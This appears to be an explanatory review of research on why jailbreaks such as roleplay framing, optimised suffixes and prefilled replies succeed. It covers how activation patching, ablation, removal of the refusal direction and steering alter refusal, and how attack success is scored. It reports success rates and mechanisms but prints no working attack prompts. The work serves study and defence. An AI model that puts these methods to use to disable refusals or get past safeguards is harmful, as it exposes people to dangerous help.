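# How interventions on a language model's internals relate to jailbreak success

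## Jailbreaks, and the ways researchers alter a model's activations

A jailbreak is a way of wording a harmful request so that a language model answers it when it would normally refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud, hacking and the like, but users and researchers keep finding wordings that get around this training. Researchers can measure how often a wording works by sending prompts and scoring the replies. To learn why it works, some use interventions, in which they change some of the numbers the model computes as it runs and see whether the refusal comes back or disappears. This requires access to the model's internals, so most of these experiments use open models, many of them small by commercial standards.

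A chat model may refuse a plain request for help breaking into a computer network, then answer the same request when it is placed in a roleplay that casts the model as an analyst in a security exercise, with a scenario and some rules about the form of the answer. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured how common this reversal is in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using four roleplays and harmful requests from two public collections (AdvBench and HarmBench). Depending on the model and the collection, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests and between 0% and 10.4% of the roleplay versions, averaged over the four roleplays. A difference in system messages may explain part of the drop, since three of the models received a short system message with the plain requests but not with the roleplay versions.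 The fourth model, Gemma, had no system message in either condition, and its refusals also fell sharply.

The harmful sentence is still there in the roleplay prompt, word for word. So what changed inside the model?

### The parts of the model that matter here

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position. The residual stream is the running vector at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to.

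Each layer makes two additions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write them as follows, with xᵢ for the residual stream at position i:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention module makes the first addition. Its attention heads work in parallel and bring in information from other positions. The feed-forward module (MLP, for multilayer perceptron) makes the second, transforming the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

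In these equations, only attention moves information between token positions, so if the word "attack" early in a prompt affects the first word of the reply, it does so through attention heads. Position i draws only on positions up to i, so later text cannot alter the activations of earlier text.

A chat template surrounds the user's words with marker tokens that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) divides a prompt into system tokens, instruction tokens (the request and any text around it) and post-instruction tokens, which close the user's turn and open the model's. The post-instruction tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ because attention has brought in information from the request. This makes them a convenient place to compare a plain prompt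 with a roleplay prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues make all their interventions at the tokens that introduce the reply.

### Roleplay, optimised suffixes and prefilled answers

*SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), sorts jailbreaks into seven types. Some use persuasion or an assumed persona, some use automatic search guided by the model's own output probabilities, and some use a second language model to rewrite the request. Others shuffle the text, spread the request over several turns, exploit a model's particular weaknesses (such as poor handling of certain languages) or generate variants of a stock template. In the survey's formal definition, which covers all seven types, an attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful prompt P, the model M produces the response M(T(P)), and the attack succeeds if a judge finds that the response fulfils the intent of P. The judge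 looks at the original P because the transformation may have made the request unrecognisable. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds, though judges differ in what they count as success.

Studies of model internals repeatedly examine three families of attack. One is roleplay, which uses ordinary language to disguise a harmful request. Chowdhury and colleagues built their roleplays from labelled segments for the persona, scenario, request, task, rules and answer cue. The settings ranged from academic threat analysis to a military briefing. This design keeps the request fixed while the experimenter varies the prompt style, meaning the form and context around the request, and adds or removes one segment at a time. They also wrote a harmless counterpart to each request, with a similar topic and grammar, to help separate the effects of the roleplay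 from those of the harmful content.

An optimised suffix is a string of tokens that an algorithm finds by search and the attacker appends to the request. It usually looks like gibberish. In GCG, the most widely used method, the algorithm searches for strings that make the model more likely to open its reply with agreement. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) reports tests of 1,200 suffixes on one small Gemma model. Each suffix was optimised on a single harmful request, and the suffixes were then tried on 741 requests. Even though they came from the same method, they varied widely in strength. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

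In a prefill attack, the attacker leaves the request unchanged but writes the first few words of the model's reply, agreeing to help, and the model continues from there. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model refused all 100 harmful requests when asked plainly, but only 3 of 100 with a prefilled opening. Larger models refused somewhat more often when prefilled. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter model.

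Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, does not change the activations over the prompt, because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. The attack must therefore act through the activations over the reply. Roleplays and suffixes are part of the prompt, so they can change the activations of every token after them.

Whether prefilling belongs with the others is also debatable. The definition from Xu and colleagues does not cover it, since T turns prompts into prompts, and they explicitly exclude it as manipulation from outside the model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also treats it as a separate threat, because the attacker needs control over how the reply begins, which a user of an ordinary chat window may lack. The distinction matters when reading results. That paper's defence, tested mainly on attacks through the prompt, reduced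 the average success rate of prefilling from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, but prefilling still succeeded in more than 83% of cases on one Llama model.

### Four ways to set an activation

Activations usually differ in many ways between prompts a model refuses and prompts it answers, but a difference alone doesn't show what caused the refusal. An activation might predict refusal very well without influencing it, if something earlier in the model causes both. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example of this problem in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Let y be the event that the model refuses and h an activation. Then p(y | h) is the probability of refusal when h happens to have a certain value, and p(y | do(h := h̃)) is the probability of refusal when an experimenter sets h to h̃ and lets the rest of the computation run as usual.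 Interventions can be used to estimate the second probability.

Where a change of prompt alters the response by way of some internal quantity, that quantity is a mediator. It can be as large as the whole output of a layer or as small as a single number. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the importance of a mediator z by its indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

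Here x is the prompt, m is the quantity the experimenter measures, z₁ is the value of z without intervention, and z₂ is the value the experimenter substitutes. As a hypothetical example, if a model refuses 90% of a set of requests normally and 20% after the substitution, the indirect effect on refusal is 70 percentage points. This effect depends on z₂ as much as on z, and the common interventions differ in their choice of z₂.

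**Activation patching** takes the new value from another run of the model:

h′ = h(other run)

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt, replaces some of the activations with the saved ones, and looks at how the output changes. The choice of source prompt determines what the experiment tests. In the paper's example, which is unrelated to safety, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model deal with the landmark, while activations from an Italian version of the original prompt would show which parts deal with the language.

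For a roleplay jailbreak, the natural source of activations is the same request asked plainly. But the plain request may have 15 tokens and the roleplay 300, so it is unclear which position should receive which activation. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem by patching only the template tokens, which line up in both prompts. Kumar and Ahuja repeat or skip activations from the plain request until the lengths match. They admit that this alignment is arbitrary, but other schemes gave them similar results.

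**Ablation** removes a component's contribution by overwriting it with zeros or with an average:

h′ = 0  or  h′ = mean of h over many prompts

The component that researchers alter might be the output of an attention head, a feed-forward module or a whole layer. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer replacing an activation with its average to replacing it with zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. They prefer patching in a value from a real run to either of these, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal working range.

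**Directional ablation** is more selective. It removes only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, and leaves everything at right angles to it untouched. In this field the direction is most often the refusal direction, the one that separates activations on refused requests from those on answered ones. Arditi and colleagues estimate it by averaging activations over harmful requests, averaging them over harmless ones, and subtracting. Let r be that direction, scaled to length 1. The projection of h on r, written h · r, is how far h extends along r, and the intervention is

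h′ = h − (h · r) r

Real activations have thousands of components, but two are enough to show what happens. Let h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of h on r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2r, which is (1.2, 1.6), leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The projection of h′ on r is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. This result is zero by construction, and would be for any h in any model.

A manipulated variable is a quantity the experimenter sets, such as the projection of 0 after the edit. A measured variable is one the experimenter reads from the model without setting it, such as the projection of 2 before the edit, or whether the model refuses afterwards.

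Experiments that use this formula can differ substantially. Arditi and colleagues apply it at every layer and every token position, so the direction never gets into the residual stream. Chowdhury and colleagues apply it at one layer and only at the tokens that introduce the reply, so later layers can write the direction back in. They also multiply the subtracted part by a strength α. With α = 0.5, the example above gives (1.4, 0.2), whose projection is 1, half the original value.

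A projection of zero may not be a normal state for the model either. If ordinary harmless requests have a projection of around 1.5 on r, an activation with projection 0 is unlike those the later layers usually receive, including those from harmless requests. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the edited vector is not guaranteed to be at a meaningful location, and reports that one model produced nonsense under directional ablation. A model that produces nonsense has stopped refusing without giving any harmful help.

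**Steering** adds a chosen vector v, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

With v = r and α = 3, the activation (2, 1) becomes (3.8, 3.4), and its projection on r rises from 2 to 5. A negative α lowers the projection. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so one that began with a projection of 4 would end at 7, whereas directional ablation brings all the projections to the same value. The steering vector is often the difference between two average activations. To repair a refusal that roleplay had removed, Chowdhury and colleagues first computed the average difference in activations between harmful requests and their harmless twins, once for plain prompts and once for roleplay prompts. They then subtracted the roleplay difference from the plain one and added the result to the activations in the roleplay run.

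Kumar and Ahuja note that an intervention does nothing if its strength, α, is too small and produces gibberish if α is too large. Even a moderate intervention may change the response only because it disturbs the computation, regardless of the vector's direction. Experimenters usually test for this with a matched-norm control, in which they repeat the intervention with an unrelated vector of equal length and check how much of the effect remains.

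### Necessity and sufficiency

These interventions can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if inserting it produces the behaviour. Ablation is naturally suited to testing necessity, and steering to testing sufficiency. Patching can test either, depending on which way the activations are copied. Copying them from a refused plain prompt into a successful roleplay jailbreak tests whether they are sufficient to restore the refusal. Copying them from the roleplay into the plain prompt tests whether the model needed the original activations to refuse. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first kind of patching denoising and the second noising, and stress that the two are not symmetric.

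They explain why with two toy circuits, which are easy to restate for refusal. Suppose a model refuses only if two internal signals are both present, one that marks the request as harmful and one that marks it as a sincere request for help. Removing either signal stops the refusal, so each is necessary. But in a jailbroken run where both are missing, restoring only one doesn't bring the refusal back, so neither is sufficient. Now suppose that either signal alone triggers a refusal. Restoring one brings the refusal back, so each is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because if one is removed from a normal run, the other still triggers the refusal. An experimenter who ran only the removal test on this second model would wrongly conclude that neither signal matters.

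Some studies test both whether a mechanism is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this for the success of suffix attacks, rather than for refusal. When they took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens just before the reply, the attacks consistently failed. They then took 300 failed attacks and patched in the attention outputs that the same request had produced at those tokens in a successful attack, and most of the failures became successes. They describe this flow of information as necessary in every case and "mostly sufficient", which is about the strongest claim the two experiments support.

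Arditi and colleagues make a broader claim, that a single direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal in each of 13 models. Ablating it made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The evidence for necessity and sufficiency therefore comes from different sets of prompts, and neither result shows that an ordinary jailbreak works by suppressing the direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses essentially the same formulas for ablating and adding a direction, but its stated purpose is only to test whether such directions are relevant to refusal. It leaves open whether they mediate refusal.

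Researchers disagree about how much a removal experiment can establish. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of whether a component is necessary, within the prompts used. Joshi and colleagues recommend running tests in both directions but hold necessity to a stricter standard. In their view, calling a component necessary means claiming that the response to a particular prompt would have been different without it. Defending that claim requires specifying what else in the model stays fixed, and an average over many prompts is not enough to establish it.

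Ablation can understate how much an attention head contributes. Researchers have found backup heads, which contribute little until an experimenter disables another head and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these heads make up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablation would then show only about 30% of what the disabled head contributes.

This kind of redundancy may explain a failure in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026). For each of four successful attacks, the experimenters zeroed the three internal features whose activity had risen most compared with the plain request. The refusal did not return in any case. They suggest that the attacks spread their effect over many features, so the rest compensate when a few are removed. This may well be right, but the result would be the same if the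 three features had risen along with the attack without contributing to it. Four attacks and a removal test alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

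## How attack success is scored before and after an intervention

To test an intervention, experimenters usually run the same jailbreak prompts twice, once with the model untouched and once with its activations edited, and compare the replies. The result depends heavily on how they score the replies, and different methods can disagree about whether the edit worked at all. Some experimenters look only at the first token, some search the text for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and some ask another language model whether the reply gives the help requested.

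### First tokens and recovery scores

The measures that take the least compute don't require a full reply. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary before it generates the first token, then converts the logits into probabilities. Refusals tend to open with particular tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot", so an experimenter can track the logits or probabilities of those tokens without generating the rest of the reply. Kumar and Ahuja rely mostly on this shortcut, although in 10.0% of the pairs they checked on a Llama model, the refused reply and the jailbroken one began with the same word.

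One common measure is the logit difference (LD), the logit of a token that opens a refusal minus the logit of one that opens an answer. Patching studies often rescale it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

In a jailbreak experiment, the clean run would use the plain request that the model refuses, and the corrupted run would use the jailbreak. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference for refusing.

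Suppose, with invented numbers, that LD is 6 for the plain request and −4 for the jailbreak. A patch that raises it to −1 has a recovery of 0.3, and one that raises it to 1 has a recovery of 0.5. If the model always picks the more likely of the two tokens, only the second patch stops the attack. So a recovery of 0.3 doesn't mean the patch would stop 30% of attacks.

Damage to the model can also look like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that breaks the computation pushes the output towards giving all tokens equal probability. In the invented example, this would move LD from −4 to about 0, a recovery of 0.4, even though the patch has not restored the refusal. They suggest checking the two logits separately, since the difference can rise because the refusal token's logit rose or because the other token's logit fell.

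Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A component may therefore look important when measured by probability only because the model was already close to undecided. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of measure can change which components an experiment identifies. They patched attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier work had found two heads that push against the right answer. Using the same pairs of prompts, Zhang and Nanda identified both heads when they measured logit difference, but only one when they measured probability.

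Heimersheim and Nanda prefer graded measures for finding components and accept yes-or-no measures for confirming a finding. Some studies report both. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), for example, reports the average drop in logit difference and the share of predictions that a patch flipped. For jailbreaks, the yes-or-no measure is closer to what matters, but even a flipped first token only predicts how the rest of the reply will go.

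### Searching for refusal phrases

A more involved method is to generate a reply and search it for stock phrases. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains "I cannot" or "As an AI", and as a non-refusal otherwise. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but the rules differ between studies. Arditi and colleagues look for the phrases anywhere in replies of up to 512 tokens. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) follows them in using a phrase list but counts only phrases at the beginning of the reply. A harmful answer that ends with "As an AI, I must advise caution" would count as a refusal under the first rule but not the second.

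Refusal phrases also vary by model and language. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) extends an existing list with phrases that particular models use, such as "I am not allowed to" for Qwen, and acknowledges that the list was designed for English.

Some methods score refusal on a graded scale. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) uses five continuations of 15 tokens for each prompt and weights each one by its probability. A full refusal scores 1, a partial refusal 0.5, and full compliance −1. Text that matches none of the patterns scores −0.5 because it may be compliance. This is risky when an edit may have made the model incoherent, since incoherent text could also score −0.5.

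*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example of how phrase matching fails. A model was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and it instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children. Phrase matching counted the warning as a successful jailbreak because it contained no stock refusal phrase.

They also tested phrase matching on human-labelled replies. It was wrong on about 6% of generic refusals, 12% of refusals specific to the request, and no more than 12% of replies that gave the requested help, but it was wrong on every incoherent reply. Phrase matching may therefore be tolerable for a model that clearly refuses or clearly helps, but it is much less suitable after an edit to the model's activations, which can make replies incoherent.

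### Judges and graded scores

An automated judge is usually another language model, and different judges measure different things. Arditi and colleagues supplement their phrase list with Llama Guard 2, which classifies text as safe or unsafe. But a reply can be unsafe without answering the request, as when a model responds to a question about fraud with insults. The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, receives the requested behaviour along with the reply and labels whether the reply is an instance of it.

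StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, developed, grades how useful the reply is. The judge decides whether the model refused and rates the reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If a reply isn't a refusal and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, its score is (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. An average of such scores is not an ASR, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half the replies were fully useful and half useless, or that all of them were mediocre. Calculating an ASR requires a cut-off, which Davis and colleagues set at 0.5.

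Souly and colleagues compared nine automated scorers with the median rating of five human labellers on 1,361 replies, which came from four models under 17 attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, some of the results were:

| Scorer | Average overestimate | Average error | Correlation with human ranking of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge (rates harmfulness) | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
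| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The last column covers attacks on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Phrase matching ranked these attacks less accurately than a random ordering would be expected to, and it tended to rank highly the attacks that people considered weak.

Souly and colleagues were testing their own scorer, so an outside comparison is useful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six evaluators on two human-labelled collections, using the same 27-billion-parameter judge model for the five that need one. On the first collection, which includes refusals, StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of replies and HarmBench on 88.3%. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, had the highest agreement at 92.3%. Its developers also built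 this collection, which might have favoured it, but JADES came first on the other collection too.

That other collection contains 330 replies, none of them refusals, which people had labelled as 73 successes and 257 failures. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, agreed with 85.5% of these labels, while a judge that called every reply a failure would have agreed with 78%. Mu's published rates imply that the JailbreakBench judge counted 85 successes, of which 55 were real, and missed another 18. Its total was close to the 73 that people had counted, but more than a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures.

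The judge model matters as much as its instructions. Souly and colleagues ran their rubric on GPT-4o-mini. When Davis and colleagues ran it on three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the average error on human-labelled StrongREJECT replies was between 0.240 and 0.389, compared with 0.077 in the table above. A study that reports StrongREJECT scores without naming the judge model therefore omits important information.

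Davis and colleagues also report that one suffix attack had an ASR of 6% with one of three judge models and 88% with another, when each judge only had to decide whether the reply complied. They attribute the gap to the judge alone, which is a little too strong because each judge model also gave feedback during its own run of the attack, so the judges were not scoring identical replies. Most of the gap probably still comes from the scoring. The scorer they propose gave between 36% and 48% for the same attack with the same three judge models.

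One scoring method has a language model reconstruct the request from the reply alone, then checks whether the reconstruction matches the original better than a set of similar decoys. It almost never mistakes a refusal for a success, but it misses many real successes, with average errors of 0.425 on substantive harmful replies and 0.519 on incomplete ones. This is worrying in an experiment meant to show that an edit stops attacks, because some of the attacks counted as stopped may still be working.

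### Non-refusal and harmful help

A model that does not refuse a harmful request may still fail to give harmful help, partly because it lacks the ability. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4, but the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks in general make models less capable, and tested this with 37 attacks. One experiment used a model without safety training, which answers harmful requests anyway, so an attack could change only the quality of its answers. The other applied the attacks to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that were best at avoiding refusals tended to lower performance the most.

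An edit to activations can also damage a model's answers. Take 100 attacked requests, with invented counts, and sort the replies into three groups:

| Reply | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 60 | 20 |
| Refusal | 30 | 35 |
| Other | 10 | 45 |

Harmful help falls by 40 points. Phrase matching can't distinguish the first row from the last, so it records only that non-refusals fell from 70 to 65, and an experimenter who used it would conclude that the edit did almost nothing. With a perfect judge of harmful help, the experimenter would conclude that the edit worked well, but might also wrongly say that it restored refusal, when refusals rose by only 5 points. The main change is that replies in the "other" group became much more common. The next step is to read those replies, which could be safe alternatives, answers to a different question, or gibberish.

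Using the same scorer for both runs does not cancel out its errors. If the error rates stay constant, the measured effect is smaller than the real one but still visible. On Mu's second collection, the JailbreakBench judge caught about 75% of real successes and wrongly counted about 12% of failures as successes. With those rates in both runs, it would report a real fall of 40 points as one of about 25. But the error rates can also change between runs. In the table, phrase matching wrongly counts 10 of the 40 failures as successes before the edit and 45 of the 80 after it, because the edit has produced the kind of reply that phrase matching gets wrong.

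The opposite mistake can happen when an experimenter removes a refusal direction. Davis and colleagues scored three models after a weight edit designed to remove it. Phrase matching gave success rates of 88% to 98%, while the other three scorers ranged from 12% to 96%. The largest disagreement was on a Qwen model, where phrase matching gave 88%, StrongREJECT 40%, and the other two 12% each. Part of this gap is probably due to the other scorers missing real successes, but the 88% isn't a reliable measure of how often the model gave harmful help. Arditi and colleagues had noted this limitation of phrase matching, so they also report a safety score.

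### From flip rates to attack success

Totals before and after an edit don't show what happened to individual requests. A fall of 40 could mean that the edit stopped 40 successful attacks, or that it stopped 45 and made 5 failed ones succeed. To separate the two, let A be the ASR before the edit and A′ = 1 − A the share of attacks that fail. Let f be the share of successes that the edit stops, and g the share of failures that it turns into successes. The successes that survive make up A(1 − f) of all requests, and the new ones make up gA′, so

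ASR after = A(1 − f) + gA′

change in ASR = gA′ − fA

Suppose A = 25%, f = 80% and g = 4% (again, invented figures). Of 100 attacked requests, 25 succeed before the edit. The edit stops 20 of these but turns 3 of the 75 failures into successes, which leaves 8 successes. The ASR falls by 17 points, from 25% to 8%. "The edit stops 80% of successful attacks" and "the edit lowers the ASR by 17 points" are both true, but a reader who sees only the first might expect a fall of 80 points, which is impossible because the ASR started at 25%.

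The same f and g can have very different results with a different baseline:

| ASR before | Successes stopped, per 100 requests | New successes, per 100 requests | ASR after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 3.8 | 4.8% | −0.2 |
| 25% | 20 | 3 | 8% | −17 |
| 75% | 60 | 1 | 16% | −59 |

This edit is almost useless against a weak attack, because there are few successes to stop and many failures that might become successes. Let A be the attack's success rate before the edit, f the share of successes the edit stops, and g the share of failures it turns into successes. The edit raises the overall success rate if g exceeds fA/(1 − A). With A = 25% and f = 80%, that threshold is about 27%.

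Many patching studies start from attacks that worked. Kumar and Ahuja keep only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak, and Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collect confirmed harmful answers as targets for repair. This makes sense when the aim is to explain or repair a success, since a refused request offers nothing to repair. But the main test can then estimate only f, because the sample contains no failed attacks from which to estimate g. Combining f with an assumption that g = 0 gives the largest fall in ASR that the data allow.

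The values of f and g must also come from the same intervention. Ben-Tov and colleagues, for example, used different interventions on successful and failed suffix attacks, so combining their two results doesn't give the effect of a single intervention on the attack success rate.

Choosing only successes also makes f sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Of the 85 replies that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes in Mu's comparison, 30 were really failures. If an edit turned those 30 into plain refusals and left the 55 real successes alone, it would appear to stop 35% of successful attacks, when it had stopped none. Random sampling causes a similar problem, since some attacks that succeeded once would fail on a second try without any edit. Always choosing the most likely token when generating both replies avoids this, and so does comparing the edited run with a fresh unedited one.

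Accurate values of f and g on harmful requests are not enough to show that an edit works well, because an edit that made the model refuse everything or reply only with nonsense would also have f = 100% and g = 0. Testing on harmless requests as well would reveal either problem. For example, when Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to one Gemma model, it declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

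General ability tests cannot replace checking whether the model still answers harmless prompts. Canesse and colleagues found that steering could leave scores on a broad knowledge test almost unchanged while making the model refuse many harmless prompts that resembled the harmful one. Chowdhury and colleagues sort replies into refusal, harmful compliance and other. They also check whether the edited model still writes coherently and gives useful answers to harmless versions of the harmful requests.

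## Internal readings that predict which attacks succeed

Researchers can study jailbreaks without editing the model by recording the activations each attack produces and checking whether they differ between attacks that succeed and attacks that fail. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. A probe that predicts success could help a developer flag risky prompts, and it suggests where an intervention might work. But it doesn't show that the property it reads influences the reply.

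### One attack, several system prompts

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, often to give the model a role. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much system prompts affect jailbreaks by running three automated attacks on seven open models, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, LAA searches for an effective prompt using the target model's token probabilities, and AutoDAN evolves new prompts from hand-written jailbreaks. The researchers generated each attack prompt once, with the model in its default configuration, and reused it unchanged under five system prompts that each describe a personality. The models always chose the most likely next token, so differences between replies could not come from random sampling.

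These are some of the attack success rates, in per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model and attack | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LAA | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-13B, LAA | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAA | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 54 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 2 | 48 |
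| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 16 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Vicuna-7B, LAA | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

The largest rise in success rate was from 2% to 58% of 50 requests. In another case, the rate fell from 54% to 2%. Without an attack, the same requests had a success rate of 0% under every system prompt, so the personality prompts did not cause harmful replies by themselves. No personality had a consistent effect. For example, the conscientious prompt that made LAA so effective against Llama-2-7B made no difference to AutoDAN on the same model.

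Park and colleagues describe all five prompts as irrelevant to safety. That is debatable for the agreeable prompt, which produced the fall to 2%, because it tells the model that it is "a moral compass". More surprisingly, the conscientious prompt produced the rise to 58%, even though it tells the model to be cautious and consider the consequences of its actions.

That rise also depends on the collection of requests. On all 520 AdvBench requests it was about as large, from 1.5% to 53.9%. On two other collections, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, the same attack on the same model had a 0% success rate under all six configurations. The researchers scored those two collections by phrase matching, which is unlikely to have missed a large rise because, in their own check, it wrongly counted 53.2% of failures as successes. Success rates against other models still varied on these two collections.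 On MaliciousInstruct, for example, LAA succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 97% of the time by default and 69% of the time with the extraverted prompt.

### Predicting success from a projection

To see whether the activations changed along with the success rate, Park and colleagues concentrated on Llama-2-13B under LAA. They recorded the activation at the last input token, just before the reply, for 50 requests under each of the six configurations. This gave 300 activations, each labelled as a success or a failure. They then trained a logistic regression probe, which estimates

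p(success | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the activation and training chooses the vector w and the number b. The direction of w is the axis they study, and the projection of h on it rises with the estimated chance of success. They call the axis "refusal-related", but they fitted it to attack outcomes. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues comes from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so the two directions need not be the same.

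Two statistics describe how well the projection predicts success. The first is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which applies to individual attacks. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher projection than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose two successes have projections of 3 and 1, and three failures have projections of 2, 0 and −1. The success has the higher projection in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that successes tend to have lower projections than failures. Adding 10 to all five projections would leave the AUROC unchanged, so a cut-off chosen on one set of prompts may fail on another even if the AUROC is high on both.

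The second statistic is the correlation coefficient r, which Park and colleagues calculate across system prompts. If zᵢ is the mean projection under system prompt i, aᵢ is the attack success rate under it, and z̄ and ā are the averages of these,

r = Σ(zᵢ − z̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.976 and an r of 0.94 in cross-validation on the prompts used to develop it. A harder test used 15 role prompts shared by internet users, such as ones for a philosophy tutor and a software performance engineer. LAA's success rate ranged from 4% to 64% under these prompts. The probe trained on the personality prompts had an AUROC of 0.890 and an r of 0.61 on the new ones.

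The role prompts were new to the probe, but the attack and the 50 harmful requests were not. Some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, and a probe that had learned to recognise the easy ones would have an AUROC above 0.5 even if it detected nothing about the role. The correlation is harder to explain this way because every role prompt was paired with the same 50 requests, so differences between requests should largely cancel out in the averages. With only 15 role prompts, though, the correlation is imprecise, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.86. An r of 0.61 means the projection accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates.

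Park and colleagues chose the system prompts, so they can attribute the changes in success rate to the prompts. But they only measured the projection, so the prompts may act through some other part of the computation that affects both the projection and the reply. In that case, returning the projection to its default value would not change the success rate. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the axis plays a causal role.

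### Harmful requests and successful attacks

Their probe learned from successful and failed attacks, whereas many safety probes learn from harmful and harmless prompts. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that probes that detected harmful requests did not also pick out the most dangerous attacks.

The researchers inserted a short learned marker into the system part of each prompt and measured how strongly certain attention heads drew on it at the final token. A classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts turned these measurements into a harmfulness score. The marker slightly disturbs the model, so they generated all the replies without it. They found the same pattern with a version of the score that works without a marker.

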